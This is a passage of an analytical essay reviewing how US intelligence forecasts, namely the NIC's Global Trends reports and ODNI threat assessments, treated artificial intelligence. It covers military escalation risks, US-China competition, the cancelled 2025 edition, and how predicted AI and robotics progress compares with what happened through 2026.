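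Under the last heading, "AI Enhanced Warfare", the NIC forecast without qualification that AI would give strong advantages to countries that build it into their armed forces. AI would improve existing weapons, defenses and security systems, and opponents would develop ways to confuse it. Elsewhere in the AI section, the NIC warned that wide adoption of AI in warfare raised the risk of misuse and of "unintended engagement or escalation".

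The National Intelligence Council explained how that danger could develop in the international chapter. Better sensors and faster weapons leave each side less time to respond. Sensors also produce more information than staff officers can absorb, so commanders rely on algorithms to interpret it and face growing pressure to "delegate or even automate" certain decisions. The faster pace makes it more likely that someone will misjudge the situation and turn a limited clash into full-scale war. Leaders might also strike first in a crisis for fear of losing their advanced weapons to a surprise attack. A chart in the full report lists "AI decisionmaking" among the factors that make war between major powers more likely. It lists leaders' fear of the losses, nuclear arsenals that can survive a first strike, and alternatives to open war such as cyberattacks among those that make it less likely.

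This is the report's best-argued passage on AI. Each step gives commanders a reason to take the next, and a war could start without anyone wanting one. The argument also does not depend on very capable AI, because a mediocre system used in haste could cause the same trouble.

The NIC thought countries might struggle to limit military AI through arms control because they define it differently, the same software has civilian uses, and commercial, often international firms develop it. The NIC listed AI among the areas where international norms were still at an early stage and future agreement was unclear. It thought a crisis that revealed the dangers of unrestrained development might give states a reason to agree on rules.

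The main report discusses autonomous weapons only briefly, most clearly in a box on terrorism, where the National Intelligence Council (NIC) suggested that autonomous delivery vehicles guided with the help of AI could let a single terrorist strike dozens of targets in one incident. *The Future of the Battlefield*, a companion NIC paper that informed the main report, covers the subject more fully. There the NIC thought it possible that by 2040 "truly autonomous, lethal weapons could roam the battlefield" and choose their own targets, because some countries might not care whether a human took part in the decision to fire.

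The companion paper also describes how AI fails more concretely than the main report does. The National Intelligence Council wrote that machine learning does very well at well-defined tasks but makes mistakes when the input is confusing or unexpected. In the chaos of combat, autonomous weapons might shut down, wander off or fire on their own side.

Its discussion of drones drew on the battle for Mosul in fall 2016, when Iraqi forces and their American allies fought to retake the city from Islamic State. At least a dozen armed drones attacked US special forces troops there with grenades and improvised explosives. Future swarms could be more dangerous because the drones would communicate and change tactics together. The NIC also pointed out that drones operating far from home need large, expensive airframes, but a small country that only wants to protect its own territory might do just as well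 with large numbers of cheap drones.

### The race for technological leadership

The National Intelligence Council treated AI as something that states compete to own, and considered the "race for technological dominance" inseparable from the rivalry between the United States and China. It expected countries that could afford to develop and adopt AI in 2021 to gain disproportionate advantages, and thought those concentrating their resources then were likely to be the technology leaders of 2040. New leaders or "hegemonies" might emerge in the 2030s. The international chapter describes a first-mover advantage in AI, biotechnology and data-driven decisions, which would help states and other groups influence populations, learn more than their competitors and prepare for shocks.

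The NIC saw advantages in both state-led and open economies and did not forecast which country would win. It said state-led economies might be better at directing resources, including access to data, and could react faster to new technology. Open economies combined private and public efforts and were more creative and competitive. Central planning could reduce variety and efficiency, and lose more money if planners backed the wrong technology.

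Other parts of the same chapter weaken the argument for early investment, because they suggest that leads don't last. The NIC wrote that new technologies spread quickly to nearly every region, that even developing countries could build on the latest advances, and that the time from invention to retirement was shrinking from decades to years. If that is right, a country that falls behind in one generation of technology can catch up in the next. The NIC partly resolved this by separating applications, which spread easily, from the talent, knowledge and supply chains behind them, which take decades to build. The case for investing early in AI therefore depends on how much of the advantage lies in things that a rival cannot copy or buy, which the NIC never worked out.

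In the economics chapter of the 2021 report, the National Intelligence Council suggested that governments might restrict trade more if they came to believe that being first in AI brought a lasting advantage. The belief could have this effect even if it was mistaken.

The international chapter also discusses networks, such as telecommunications, finance, data flows and manufacturing supply chains, that let their owners gather information or cut off rivals. The NIC paid much more attention to China's position in 5G mobile networks than to the advanced chips that AI developers need. The AI section briefly mentions computing capability as one of three things that enable AI, along with data and fast communications, but only data has its own heading.

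Large technology companies complicate the race between the two states. The NIC wrote that these companies had resources and influence that rivaled or surpassed those of some states, and that their interest in selling worldwide could conflict with a government's interest in keeping control of technology. According to the economics chapter, "superstar" firms, the world's largest and most profitable companies in all industries, captured about 80 percent of the economic profit made in 2017 by companies with revenues over $1 billion. The NIC named machine learning as one factor that would help superstar firms keep growing, and expected governments to regulate them like public utilities or possibly break them up. It did not consider what would happen if a few private companies, rather than a government, built the most capable AI.

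### AI in the five scenarios

The NIC built its scenarios around three questions: how severe global challenges become, how states and other groups engage with the world, and what states prioritize. None is about how fast technology advances.

| Scenario | What AI does by 2040 |
|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | Joint research on AI, biotechnology and other fields brings an economic boom; the United States and its allies lead in AI by the mid-2030s |
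| A World Adrift | No stated role; technology in general fails to provide solutions, and China helps other governments with surveillance |
| Competitive Coexistence | No stated role; the United States and China compete for technological dominance, and China's camp relies on public surveillance |
| Separate Silos | Helps some states adapt to the collapse of trade and makes closed economic blocs viable |
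| Tragedy and Mobilization | No stated role; the important technologies concern food, climate, energy and health |

AI matters most in the Renaissance of Democracies scenario. Democracies pool their research, which raises productivity. Their governments can then afford better services and regain citizens' trust. The new technologies also quickly identify and debunk false information, the opposite of what the NIC feared in its chapters on technology and society. China and Russia fall behind because repression drives their leading scientists and entrepreneurs to seek asylum in the West.

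The Federation of American Scientists (2021) pointed out that this last step did not match US immigration policy at the time. It quoted Doug Rand and Lindsay Milliken, who had warned that the United States, still a top destination for AI students and professionals, might not remain one for long. The Federation thought such discrepancies could make the report useful by showing where policy would have to change for the scenario to come true. The criticism bears on the whole argument about a race, because the NIC had named talent as a core element of technological supremacy.

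In the Separate Silos scenario, the NIC listed AI with energy technologies and 3D printing as advances that keep the blocs going. It also wrote that innovation withers because countries cannot attract foreign talent or collaborate across borders. The NIC didn't explain how AI advances enough to sustain the blocs while innovation in general declines.

Press coverage stressed the rivalry. *New intel report sees 'global trends' impacting potential conflicts* (Bertuca, 2021), in the trade publication Inside Defense, reported that all the scenarios involved some form of strategic competition between the United States and China. This slightly overstates the pattern, since in the Tragedy and Mobilization scenario China and the European Union lead a joint effort against hunger and climate change. World Politics Review's *The U.S. Intelligence Community’s Harrowing Take on Our Possible Futures* named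 technological innovation as one of four pressures on institutions, along with demographic shifts, economic turbulence and climate change.

None of the five scenarios includes lasting job losses from AI or a war that escalates because machines make decisions too fast, although the NIC had considered both. In Separate Silos, decades of job losses help break up the world economy, but the NIC names only globalization as their cause. No scenario includes AGI. In all five, AI is at most one useful technology among several, which leaves much the same gap as in the four scenarios of 2012.

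### GPT-3 and the research of 2020

The 2021 report does not mention language models, although OpenAI had published GPT-3 in May 2020, ten months before the date on the report. GPT-3 was a neural network with 175 billion adjustable numbers, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection drawn mostly from the internet. Given a few examples in its instructions, it could do a surprising range of tasks, including translating, answering questions, doing simple arithmetic and writing in a particular style, although nobody had trained it specifically for any of them. In one of OpenAI's tests, people tried to tell its short news articles from ones written by humans and were right about 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

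GPT-3 did not fit the NIC's chart. It did too many tasks to count as narrow AI, but it was nowhere near AGI, because it made up facts and often failed at problems that needed several steps of reasoning. It also complicated the claim that data would be king. Much of its training text was on the public internet, where any well-funded laboratory could collect something similar, but most laboratories lacked the computing power and engineers to use it.

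Another result from OpenAI bears more directly on forecasting. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published a paper on how language models improve as they grow. They measured each model's loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts text, and found that it fell smoothly and predictably with more data, larger models and more computation. For computation, in the best case, the relation was roughly

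loss ∝ (computation)^−0.05

so ten times as much computation cut the loss by about 11 percent. Some of these trends held over a range of more than a millionfold. The NIC said it had chosen its structural forces because it could project them from available data and evidence, and here was exactly that sort of evidence for AI. It had limits, since nobody knew which abilities a given loss would bring, or whether the trend would continue. But it gave a reason to expect that companies could make language models better simply by spending more money on them.

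The omission is harder to excuse than the NIC's failure to notice AlexNet in 2012. The report includes COVID-19 deaths and polling results from 2021, so its text could still be changed early that year, and newspapers had covered GPT-3 widely in 2020. The NIC was also willing to discuss particular products, since the report covers Libra, a digital currency that Facebook proposed but never launched. In the NIC's defense, GPT-3 was unreliable, and many researchers doubted that larger versions would be much better. But one sentence saying that experts disagreed about this would have been enough.

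The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave AI far more attention in its final report, published that same month, on March 1, 2021. Congress had created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. The commission warned that the United States was unprepared for competition in AI and that China could overtake it within a decade. It proposed raising federal spending on non-defense AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. It also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and to affirm publicly that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

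The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the commission had several hundred pages for one subject and a mandate to recommend policy, while the NIC had a few pages and a rule against advocating policy. They agreed on the main point, that AI was a contest with China in which early investment mattered. But the commission identified chips as an area where a lead might last, the step missing from the NIC's argument. The NIC could have asked Jason Matheny, a member of the commission, about this, since the report's acknowledgments thank him for comments on early drafts and outlines.

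## The cancelled 2025 edition and later US intelligence assessments of AI

The National Intelligence Council (NIC) finished its 2021 report before ChatGPT existed. The edition due in 2025 would have been its first chance to revise what it had written about AI. The Strategic Futures Group, the NIC team that wrote Global Trends, had produced a draft, but in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, closed the group and stopped the report. The intelligence agencies' public view of AI since ChatGPT appears mainly in the Annual Threat Assessment, which concentrates on the coming year.

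### The dispute over the cancellation

Gabbard closed the Strategic Futures Group as part of "ODNI 2.0", a plan to shrink the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) by nearly half and save more than $700 million a year. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the plan lists expected savings for four of the bodies the office was cutting back or closing, from $7 million a year for its center on foreign influence to $40 million for the National Intelligence University. It lists none for the Strategic Futures Group, and ODNI instead justified that closure by criticizing the content of the group's work.

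ODNI said the group had neglected its purpose and that members of a "deep state" in the intelligence agencies had used the group to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed the 2025 draft and found that it violated professional standards of analysis. ODNI said this was done to promote a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

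If the draft did violate those standards, Gabbard had a good reason to hold it back. The standards require analysts to describe their sources, explain how uncertain they are and consider alternatives, and a 20-year forecast that failed to do this would be of little use. But ODNI did not say which standard it meant or quote any of the draft. The complaint about the President's priorities is weaker, because the same standards require analysts to be independent of political considerations.

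Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA analyst, replied in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, published in The National Interest. He thought the accusations would sound nonsensical to anyone who knew the earlier editions and how the NIC produced them. He doubted that any intelligence product was further removed from current policy debates than Global Trends, apart from answers to narrow technical questions such as the range of a foreign artillery piece. He pointed to the reports' long horizon and the NIC's practice of identifying possible problems without proposing solutions. He also credited earlier editions with anticipating global pandemics and increased migration.

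Pillar makes a good case that the series as a whole was not used to promote partisan policy. However, his evidence comes from the earlier editions, so it can't establish that the 2025 draft was sound. A forecast can also favor one side without recommending anything, by stressing some trends over others.

Other former officials thought the real problem was the report's warnings about climate change, which they told The New York Times had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. This is plausible, since the environment was one of the four structural forces in the 2021 report, but it is an inference about motive. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the report had ever served a political agenda and called Gabbard's attack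 on the staff's professionalism "basically offensive and wrong". He was not neutral either, because much of the work on the draft was presumably done while he was in the White House.

ODNI could settle much of this argument by publishing the draft together with its reviewers' objections.

### The missing draft

The public does not know what the draft said about AI. ODNI's description of the draft is about politics, and the critics' replies are about climate change and the staff's integrity. The word "all" in ODNI's complaint is too sweeping to show that the draft also clashed with the President's priorities on AI, though it would mean that if taken literally.

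As of December 2026, ODNI had not released the draft, and no leaked copy seems to have appeared. ODNI's *Reports & Publications 2026* (2026), an archived list from Gabbard's time in office, includes releases on COVID-19, government surveillance and the first impeachment of President Trump, but no Global Trends report. Gabbard resigned in May 2026 (Common Dreams, *'Good Riddance'*, 2026), and the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as her permanent successor on July 28 (Arcand, *Senate Confirms Tulsi Gabbard's Permanent Successor*, 2026). Neither appears to have announced a replacement for the report.

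Reviving the series would take time because, as Straight Arrow News pointed out, a new administration would have to install a team and gather a great deal of data. Earlier administrations received a report that staff had prepared under their predecessors. On the old schedule, the next edition would be due around January 2029, so work would have to start well before then.

As part of the reorganization, Gabbard also told the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, to invest in solutions to near-term problems "rather than investing in long-term concepts" that might never prove relevant.

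### AI in the threat assessments of 2023 to 2026

Federal law requires the Annual Threat Assessment. It covers "the most direct, serious threats" to the United States, mainly over the next year, according to the introduction to ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). The NIC, which survived the reorganization, prepares it with all the intelligence agencies. It therefore carries more official weight than Global Trends, which gave only the NIC's perspective.

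| Year | Main discussion of AI | Dangers it covers | Human control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A section on new technologies | Technology spreading faster than rules; surprise breakthroughs | Only a general reference to "dangerous outcomes" |
| 2024 | A section on disruptive technology | Deepfakes, computer viruses, chemical weapons, repression | Not discussed |
| 2025 | Parts of the chapters on China and Russia | Chinese leadership in AI, propaganda, military use | Not discussed |
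| 2026 | Its own section, about a page long | Loss of US leadership, military use, autonomy | One sentence on control and one on autonomy |

ODNI (2023) released that year's assessment on March 8, a little over three months after ChatGPT's release. The technology section does not mention chatbots or language models. Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, warned there that new technologies, particularly AI and biotechnology, were spreading faster than companies and governments could "shape norms, protect privacy, and prevent dangerous outcomes". She wrote that powerful computers, large data sets and machine learning could together have "broad yet unidentified consequences" for defense, the economy and political stability. This acknowledged the uncertainty but gave readers little to prepare for. The section is more specific about hardware, stating that in June 2022 China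 had 173 of the world's most powerful supercomputers and the United States had 128.

A year later, ODNI (2024) reused the sentence about norms but replaced the part about dangerous outcomes with a reference to civil liberties, privacy and ethics. Taylor (2024), in *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*, called advances in AI and biotechnology a major focus of the document, although the section on both takes up only about a page. ODNI wrote that AI was entering its "industrial age", with possible side effects ranging from rampant deepfakes to AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. It also wrote that Russia was developing deepfakes that could fool experts, and that governments were likely to use generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, against critics living abroad.

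ODNI did not explain how AI would help anyone make a chemical weapon, but its discussion of medicine suggests a way. It noted that machine learning can predict how a potential drug will behave in the body, which saves laboratory work on compounds that would fail. A model that predicts which molecules would harm patients could presumably also help someone find molecules to use as a weapon.

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) has no section on AI. It is organized by "actor or perpetrator", first criminals and terrorists, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so AI comes up only where one of them uses it. China almost certainly had a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Its military probably planned to use large language models to create fake news, imitate people and support "attack networks".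 In 2024 pro-China accounts had already used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion. Russia was using AI to make deepfakes and to counter drones in Ukraine.

The passage on language models covers a possibility the NIC had not considered in its 2021 report, that AI might write propaganda. But a list of perpetrators has no obvious place for accidents or for systems that behave in ways nobody intended.

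ODNI gave AI its own section in the assessment it released on March 18, 2026. ODNI (2026) called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and wrote that armed forces had already used it in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. AI might also help design weapons, affect cyber operations and give uncrewed vehicles more autonomy. ODNI named China as the most capable competitor, with a large pool of talent, extensive data and government funding.

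The section also covers what AI developers need in more detail than the NIC did in 2021. ODNI explained that advanced chips make it possible to train the largest models and that only a few regions can design and manufacture these chips. It stated as fact that leadership in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, but added that other countries' progress was challenging it. The NIC left open in 2021 how long such a lead might last, and the question is still unanswered.

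Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) observed that neither the document nor the Senate hearing on it meaningfully discussed AI in disinformation, election interference or the spread of autocracy. At the equivalent hearing in 2024, by contrast, a State Department official warned that generative AI would make election interference easier for groups with few resources, and CIA Director William Burns described AI-generated videos that encouraged lone attackers.

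The danger is unlikely to have gone away in a year. In 2025 ODNI had expected China to become bolder in its influence operations as AI made them more effective and harder to detect. But the administration's priorities had changed, and its reorganization plan scaled back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which ODNI called redundant and accused of helping to justify censorship. Gabbard (2026) told senators that the new assessment followed a set structure of priorities, and also cited the President's National Security Strategy. A threat can therefore be left out of the annual assessment because officials no longer give it priority, even if it is as serious as before.

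At the same hearing, according to Defense One, Gabbard described a data-extortion operation from the previous August in which the perpetrators used an AI tool against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. The written assessment's section on cyber threats does not mention AI.

### One sentence about control

In the 2026 assessment, ODNI called it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". After listing military and intelligence uses, it also called for careful engineering to reduce the risks of AI autonomy before such applications are widely deployed. These are the most direct statements about human control in the four assessments' discussions of technology. In 2024, ODNI had warned of "unintended consequences", but its examples were mostly things that people might do with AI.

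The sentence combines loss of control with bad use of AI by people who are still in control. For example, an officer who relies on an AI system to choose a target and hits a school may have been able to stop the system at any time. The two problems need different remedies, and ODNI did not explain how either would arise, which systems might cause it or what the warning signs would be.

Lack of space only partly excuses ODNI for not explaining loss of control in similar detail to quantum computing, since a page would have been enough. On the next page, it discussed quantum computers powerful enough to break today's encryption, which no country has yet built. In a few paragraphs, it explained what such a machine could do, which financial, medical and government information it would expose, and which technical obstacles remain.

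### What a yearly list leaves out

A yearly assessment has advantages for a subject that changes as fast as AI. A Global Trends report from early 2025 would be missing a lot by the end of 2026, while ODNI can correct its threat assessment every March. Readers can also check the yearly assessment's statements sooner, and the agencies have to agree on them.

Despite its one-year focus, ODNI's 2026 assessment projected that missile threats to the United States would grow from more than 3,000 missiles to more than 16,000 by 2035. It made no comparable projection for AI, such as how much work AI systems might do without supervision or how many countries might be able to build the most capable ones.

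The larger difference is that the threat assessment is about dangers to the United States, most of them from foreign states and groups. Effects of AI that come from American companies, or that do harm without an enemy, fit poorly into it. The 2026 section on AI mentions economic competitiveness but not what automation might do to workers, which had its own box in the NIC's 2021 report. A threat assessment also gives the agencies' best current judgment and offers no alternative futures to compare. It is of little help to officials planning schools, pensions or arms control for the 2040s.

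As a result, the public has no account of how the NIC would have changed its long-range thinking after ChatGPT. It might have dropped the sharp division between narrow AI and AGI, written a scenario in which AI changes the balance of power, or done neither. The agencies may well have studied these questions in secret. ODNI offers policymakers more information in classified settings, but Global Trends was also written for outside readers, who don't have access to it.

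Think tanks have filled part of the gap. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) belongs to a yearly series on trends and uncertainties over the coming decade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (July 2026) reports a survey of foreign policy experts on how advanced AI and its governance would affect the world order by 2035. The survey treats AI's capabilities as a major uncertainty, unlike the NIC's scenarios of 2012 and 2021. But both studies look only about ten years ahead, half as far as Global Trends did.

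## Expected and actual AI capabilities, 2012 to 2026

In the 2012 report, the National Intelligence Council expected machines to take over routine physical work and said almost nothing about machines that could write, program or do mathematics. Progress came in roughly the opposite order. Large language models now do all three, while most robots still work in factories and warehouses or vacuum floors.

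OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. This was twice the share in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

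AI has gone further in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the volunteers who maintain Lean certified it the next day.

Models of the same generation still fail at things most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people can easily answer. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Models are also weak at original research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch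 AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and the better model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain.

### Why language and code came first

Because LLMs learn to predict text, every sentence on the internet can serve as a training example without anyone labeling it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which would take a person some 5,000 years to read at eight hours a day. Robots have no comparable record of movement to learn from. A video of someone folding a shirt shows where the hands go but not how hard they grip. In 2023, researchers from 21 institutions pooled their robot data in a project called Open X-Embodiment and got about a million recorded movements.

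Mistakes also do less harm and are easier to correct in software than in physical work. An agent that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and try again for a few cents, and a proof checker can simply reject a bad proof. A robot that drops a patient cannot undo the fall. Even a small error rate matters over a long task, because a machine that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and cannot correct itself finishes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time.

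The third reason is that perception and movement are much harder than they seem to people, who do both without thinking. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could more easily reach adult level on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He suggested that seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while the skills needed for intelligence tests had very little time to evolve.

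The National Intelligence Council recognized part of this, since it named robots' poor understanding of their surroundings as a major barrier to using them outside factories. It does not seem to have considered that most of the problem would not apply to software without a body.

### Factory robots

More than 1.2 million industrial robots were in operation in 2012. The stock reached 5 million in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. That is growth of about 12 percent a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, and IFR expects them to install 806,000 in 2029.

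People still do most factory work. IFR (2026) puts the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one robot for about 66 people. South Korea has the highest density, and even there manufacturers employ about nine people per robot. Some production runs without any human labor, but this was already true in 2012. Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, had been running parts of its own production unattended for weeks at a time since the early 2000s.

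The NIC was more accurate about who would build the machines. In 2012 it thought that Asian manufacturers had the skills to develop new kinds of automation and were poised to dominate many emerging markets. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59 percent of the world total, and Chinese suppliers made 55 percent of those.

The NIC's corresponding forecast from 2021, that automation "almost certainly" would spread quickly in countries with aging workforces, looks weaker. In 2025, by IFR's count, robot installations rose 20 percent in China but fell 19 percent in Japan, 8 percent in Germany and 11 percent in Italy. South Korea's installations have stayed at about 31,000 a year since 2019. In India, where the workforce is still growing, installations rose by an average of 27 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, from a low base. One weak year can't refute a 20-year forecast, and the aging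 countries already had a lot of robots. But a planner who relied on age alone to predict where robots would spread fastest would have been wrong about most of the aging countries other than China.

### Driverless taxis and tractors

The self-driving cars of 2012 needed an attentive person behind the wheel. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, now carries paying passengers without a driver in 15 US cities. It gave 15 million rides in 2025 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

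Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, covers 30 cities. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, cautions that the service is at very different stages in these cities and is only testing in some. Wuhan was its showcase, and in 2025 Baidu said that each car there earned enough to cover its direct running costs. At the end of March 2026, a number of cars stopped working at once, and Apollo Go suspended commercial rides in the city. In November it was still preparing a phased return. Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometers worldwide in the third quarter, according to Baidu's results as reported in *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). Waymo's cars drove over 50 million in California alone.

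The NIC had hoped that self-driving cars could begin to ease congestion and reduce accidents. The evidence so far suggests that they add to congestion. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, using figures from California's regulator, that Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9 percent of the miles they drove in the state between July and September. Human taxi drivers also drive without passengers, so the effect on traffic depends on how Waymo's riders would otherwise have traveled.

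The safety record is better. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California that quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, counting even the slightest contact. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and found that its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries.

The cars still rely on remote staff, who helped them about four times per 100 rides, according to Hubbard. The service is also expensive to run and expand. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. In 2012 the NIC correctly identified safe and reliable operation in populated areas as the key problem. Companies needed most of the following decade to solve it in a limited number of cities.

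In 2012 the NIC forecast that autonomous tractors would begin taking on a full range of roles on large farms by 2022. In January 2022 John Deere announced a fully autonomous tractor for sale, but it could only till soil, and the company's target for growing corn and soybeans without drivers was 2030. The forecast just about came true if "begin" is read generously, but it was several years too early as a guide to how farms would work in 2022.

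### Care robots and humanoids

The NIC's forecast that care robots would perform only specialized functions has been accurate so far. One of its two examples was surgical support, and a surgeon still controls the instruments in most surgical robots. Hospitals and clinics bought 8,400 surgical robots in 2025, 57 percent more than in 2024, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

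In the other example, help with daily living, adoption of robots has been slow even in Japan, where the NIC expected them to make an unusually large difference. The anthropologist James Wright, who studied Japanese care homes, cites a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 institutions in which only about 10 percent had introduced any care robot. He found that the robots he observed tended to create work for staff, who had to move, clean and supervise them.

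Humanoid robots could still prove the forecast wrong in the four years before 2030, because the advances in AI that produced LLMs are also improving robots. Companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to IFR figures based on a sample of suppliers. IFR adds that most current uses are specialized and that many need a person to steer the robot remotely.

### Was data king?

The National Intelligence Council wrote in 2021 that data would be king, but computing power mattered at least as much for language models. OpenAI had shown in *AI and Compute* (2018) that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every three to four months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold.

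Company spending gives a rough idea of the balance between computing power and data in AI development. Hong reported that Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, most of it for AI servers, networks and data centers. In 2024, Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. The comparison is loose because the same servers also run finished products, but the gap is very wide.

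Data was still important. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It outperformed a model four times its size that DeepMind had trained with the same amount of computing on about a fifth as much text. Developers had been using too little data for the size of their models. But companies that already owned data did not get the advantage the NIC had expected. OpenAI, which released ChatGPT, owned no search engine, social network or phone system.

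Developers have also learned to produce training data with models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model trained on mathematics and programming problems. The model generated many attempted solutions, a program checked the final answers, and training made successful approaches more likely. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, although this training included no human-written solutions. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, which helps explain why AI advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming.

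The NIC's heading fits robots and self-driving cars much better than it fits language models. A robotaxi company has to collect most of its driving data on the road, and rivals can't download it. The heading may come to fit language models better before the NIC's forecast period ends in 2040. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, which could make private collections more valuable.

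### The AGI chart

In 2021 the NIC called the emergence of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "unclear", and people still disagree about whether it is close. Part of the trouble is that the chart's vertical axis treats machine intelligence as a single quantity that rises over time. Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was beyond almost any human mathematician, but models of that generation misread pictures that few adults would get wrong. No single height on the chart describes both abilities. The NIC's definition of AGI has the same weakness, because it implies that a machine would reach the whole human capacity to understand and learn at once.

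The NIC's caution about the date still looks reasonable. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier forecasts. Both dates fall after the 2021 report's horizon.

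These answers date from April and May 2026, before the mathematical results of the autumn. The question also sets a strict standard, because a single occupation that proved hard to automate would delay the date. Systems that fall well short of that standard could still change a great deal before 2040.

### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI specialists taken at about the same time as the reports show whether the NIC did worse than people in the field. In the earliest, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in two conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in AI. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, first in 2016 and several times since. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey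 in 2019. All of these surveys asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a given chance of existing, but they defined human-level AI differently.

| Survey | Responses | What machines must be able to do | 50 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | 2061 |
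| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | Do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker paid to do them | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | As in 2016 | 2047 |

The 10 percent estimates in Müller and Bostrom's survey are more telling for the 2012 report, which looked ahead to 2030. The median respondent saw a 10 percent chance that a machine would be able to do most human jobs by 2022. Among the most cited authors, the median year was 2024. Both dates are well before 2030. The NIC never raised the possibility, although it discussed a collapse of the euro and solar storms.

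Müller and Bostrom's sample is clearly biased. Only 31 percent of the people they invited answered, and the largest group had attended a conference on AGI, so many were probably enthusiasts. Most of the answers also came too late for the NIC to use in its 2012 report, but the NIC consulted widely for that report and could have asked the same people the same question.

The 2016 survey gives a similar result for the 2017 report. Respondents put the 10 percent date at 2025, ten years before that report's horizon.

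The median forecasts are unstable. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2016 when machines would be able to do every task, the median answer was 45 years away. When they asked about every occupation, it was 122 years, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became famous, the median date for every task became thirteen years earlier.

The specialists also got the order of progress wrong. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, but none could by then. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do so by the end of 2022. They expected AI to routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals only around 2059, but this came more than thirty years early. The NIC's assumption that routine physical work would be automated first was therefore common,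 even among people who built these systems.

### What published results showed by early 2021

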